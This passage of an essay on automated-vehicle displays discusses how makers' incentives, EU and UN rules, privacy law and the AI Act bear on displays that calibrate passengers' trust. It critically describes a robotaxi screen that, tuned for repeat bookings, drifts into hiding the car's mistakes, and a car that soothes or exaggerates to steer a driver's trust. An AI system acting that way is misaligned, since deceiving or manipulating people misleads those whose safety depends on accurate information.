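Makers also have a strong interest in preventing overtrust, which can lead to a fatal crash and then to lawsuits, a recall and years of bad publicity. But the incentive to keep rides pleasant is more immediate than the incentive to prevent crashes. A display that shows the car's uncertainty may make thousands of rides slightly less pleasant this month, while the crash it prevents might have happened three years from now, and nobody will know that it was prevented.

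A robotaxi firm could deceive its passengers without intending to. Suppose it tests two displays and keeps the one that leads to more repeat bookings. Like an optimiser that learns from ratings, the firm may come to favour displays that hide the car's mistakes. After twenty such trials, the screen could be very reassuring but tell passengers very little, even though each decision looked like ordinary product improvement.

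The law tries to prevent misleading impressions mainly by regulating the words used to describe a system. Regulation 171 forbids manufacturers from describing a Level 2 system in customer information in a way that would mislead people about its capabilities, limits or level of automation. Its introduction adds that marketing should avoid terms that national authorities have deemed misleading. But a picture can mislead without any false statement. A smooth animation with every car neatly in its lane suggests that the software tracks traffic more reliably than it may in fact do.

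Requiring makers to explain more would not necessarily fix this, because they may not know the real reasons either. Japan has asked UN experts to consider automated driving systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. Its paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists limited visibility into how these systems make decisions as one of the concerns. If the maker can't see why the model slowed the car, a message such as "Slowing for a pedestrian" would be a plausible guess.

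### Cameras, heartbeats and the law

Since July 2024, EU law has required drowsiness and attention warnings in all new vehicles (European Commission, 2021). The EU's General Safety Regulation defines these warnings as coming from a system that judges how alert the driver is by analysing the vehicle's systems, and alerts them when necessary. Under the same regulation, the system may not keep more data than it needs, must delete the data immediately after processing and may not share them with third parties.

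A trust estimator would fit badly within those limits, because the car would have to store data about a person over several weeks to learn how her gaze changes when she is uneasy. A maker would need separate legal grounds to use the drowsiness camera's data for this.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to health data and to biometric data that identify a person. A camera that tracks someone's eyes without identifying them probably falls outside both categories, although the recordings are still personal data. A pulse reading that the car uses to infer anxiety could well count as health data, for which the maker would normally need explicit consent. Consent must be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. It is doubtful that passengers consent freely if the only taxi available at midnight requires it. A car's owner also can't consent for a friend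 who is riding in it.

The EU's AI Act also regulates emotion recognition systems, which it defines as AI that infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The definition excludes fatigue detection, and the Act's explanatory recitals give detecting tiredness in drivers as an example. Trust is a borderline case. It is an attitude and isn't among the Act's examples of emotions, but software that infers fear from someone's face to estimate her trust would fall within the definition. Software that predicts whether she intends to take over arguably would too.

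The Act lists emotion recognition among its high-risk uses, and people exposed to it have a right to know about it. The Act also bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. A haulage firm might therefore defend a system that detects panic in its lorry drivers on safety grounds, but not one that checks whether they are happy with the new lorries. For AI used as a vehicle safety component, the Act mostly leaves the detailed requirements to vehicle law, which so far includes little about estimating trust.

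The safest way to protect privacy is often not to collect the data. The car can instead ask a passenger one question, whether she wants more or fewer announcements, and she knows what she has revealed. If a maker uses sensors, it can process their signals inside the car and delete them at the end of the ride, but the system must then adapt to the passenger from scratch on every ride.

### Informing or manipulating?

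A Level 2 car entering fog might give its driver one of three messages. It could tell her that its sensors have a shorter range in fog. It could tell her that everything is under control, in a voice chosen because she seems tense. Or it could exaggerate and announce that the sensors are failing, because she tends to ignore milder warnings.

The first message informs her and gives her a reason to change her trust, and it would be different if the car's sensors worked well in fog. The second would sound just as convincing in a car whose sensors were about to stop detecting the road. It works by changing her mood, and it might stop working if she knew why the car had chosen that voice. These are the usual marks of manipulation, which influences people regardless of the facts and relies on them not noticing how it works.

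A designer could reply that every display does this to some degree, because its colours and layout affect people whether or not anyone planned it. Airline pilots use a calm voice in turbulence, and few passengers feel wronged. Fear is also unpleasant in itself, so soothing a passenger in a safe Level 4 taxi helps her even if she learns nothing from it.

This defence of the calm voice is fair as long as the words are true and the passenger has no decision to make that depends on the danger. It is much weaker for a Level 2 driver, who needs her unease if it keeps her eyes on the road. The calm voice may also have less effect than either side assumes, since soothing reasons did not reduce perceived risk significantly more than neutral ones in the experiment by Jin's group.

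A personalised voice is harder to defend. A pilot speaks to the whole cabin in the same way, but a car could learn which tone lowers one woman's pulse, and she couldn't easily tell that the tone was affecting her. However, the car could use the same knowledge to find the warning she is least likely to miss.

The exaggerated warning is the hardest case because it is meant to help. It may bring an overtrusting driver's attention back to the road, which would also help protect the people in the cars ahead. But it replaces one false belief with another. She may conclude that the car handles fog worse than it does, or discover that the sensors were fine and discount the next alarm. A louder or earlier warning with accurate words would get much of the benefit without these problems.

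The AI Act bans subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover a voice that lulls a Level 2 driver into looking away, if the maker designed it to deceive. It probably wouldn't cover the robotaxi screen that became less informative through twenty rounds of testing, because nobody set out to deceive the passengers and the screen may never harm any of them.

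### Disclosure, consent and outside tests

Disclosure is easy and makes it harder to influence people without their knowledge. A car could tell the passenger that it is using a calmer voice because they seemed tense, and offer to switch it off. Some people would find this creepy, which is useful for the designer to know. But disclosure may not change much. When Honeycutt and colleagues told people that software was learning from their feedback, it made no significant difference to their trust.

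Consent is more meaningful when people give it in advance. A driver who knows that she gets complacent could ask the car to be strict with her on long motorway trips, much as people set an alarm they know they will resent. She has then chosen the influence herself, but her consent can't justify a display that makes her less careful, because the people in other cars haven't agreed to the risk.

An independent laboratory could test whether a display makes trust more accurate by running the kind of calibration test described earlier, in which it varies how well a simulated car drives and checks whether people's trust and attention change to match. Disclosure and consent can't establish this, because users don't know how good the car is.

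Personalised displays make such tests more difficult, because testing only the factory settings reveals little about the many other versions people may end up using. A fixed core helps because testers can check it once for everyone. For the rest, they could test the personalising software by having nervous and confident volunteers use it in a car with known faults, and seeing whether it learns to hide those faults.

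UN Regulation 157 lets a manufacturer replace its example symbols with another design if the manufacturer can show, in documents that independent assessors review, that drivers will perceive the new design equally well. Regulators could build on this by asking for similar evidence that people understand the car's limits, and by making it part of the safety case under Regulation 185. They would also have to specify how to check that evidence. According to a British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 185 already contains requirements with no provisions for assessing them.
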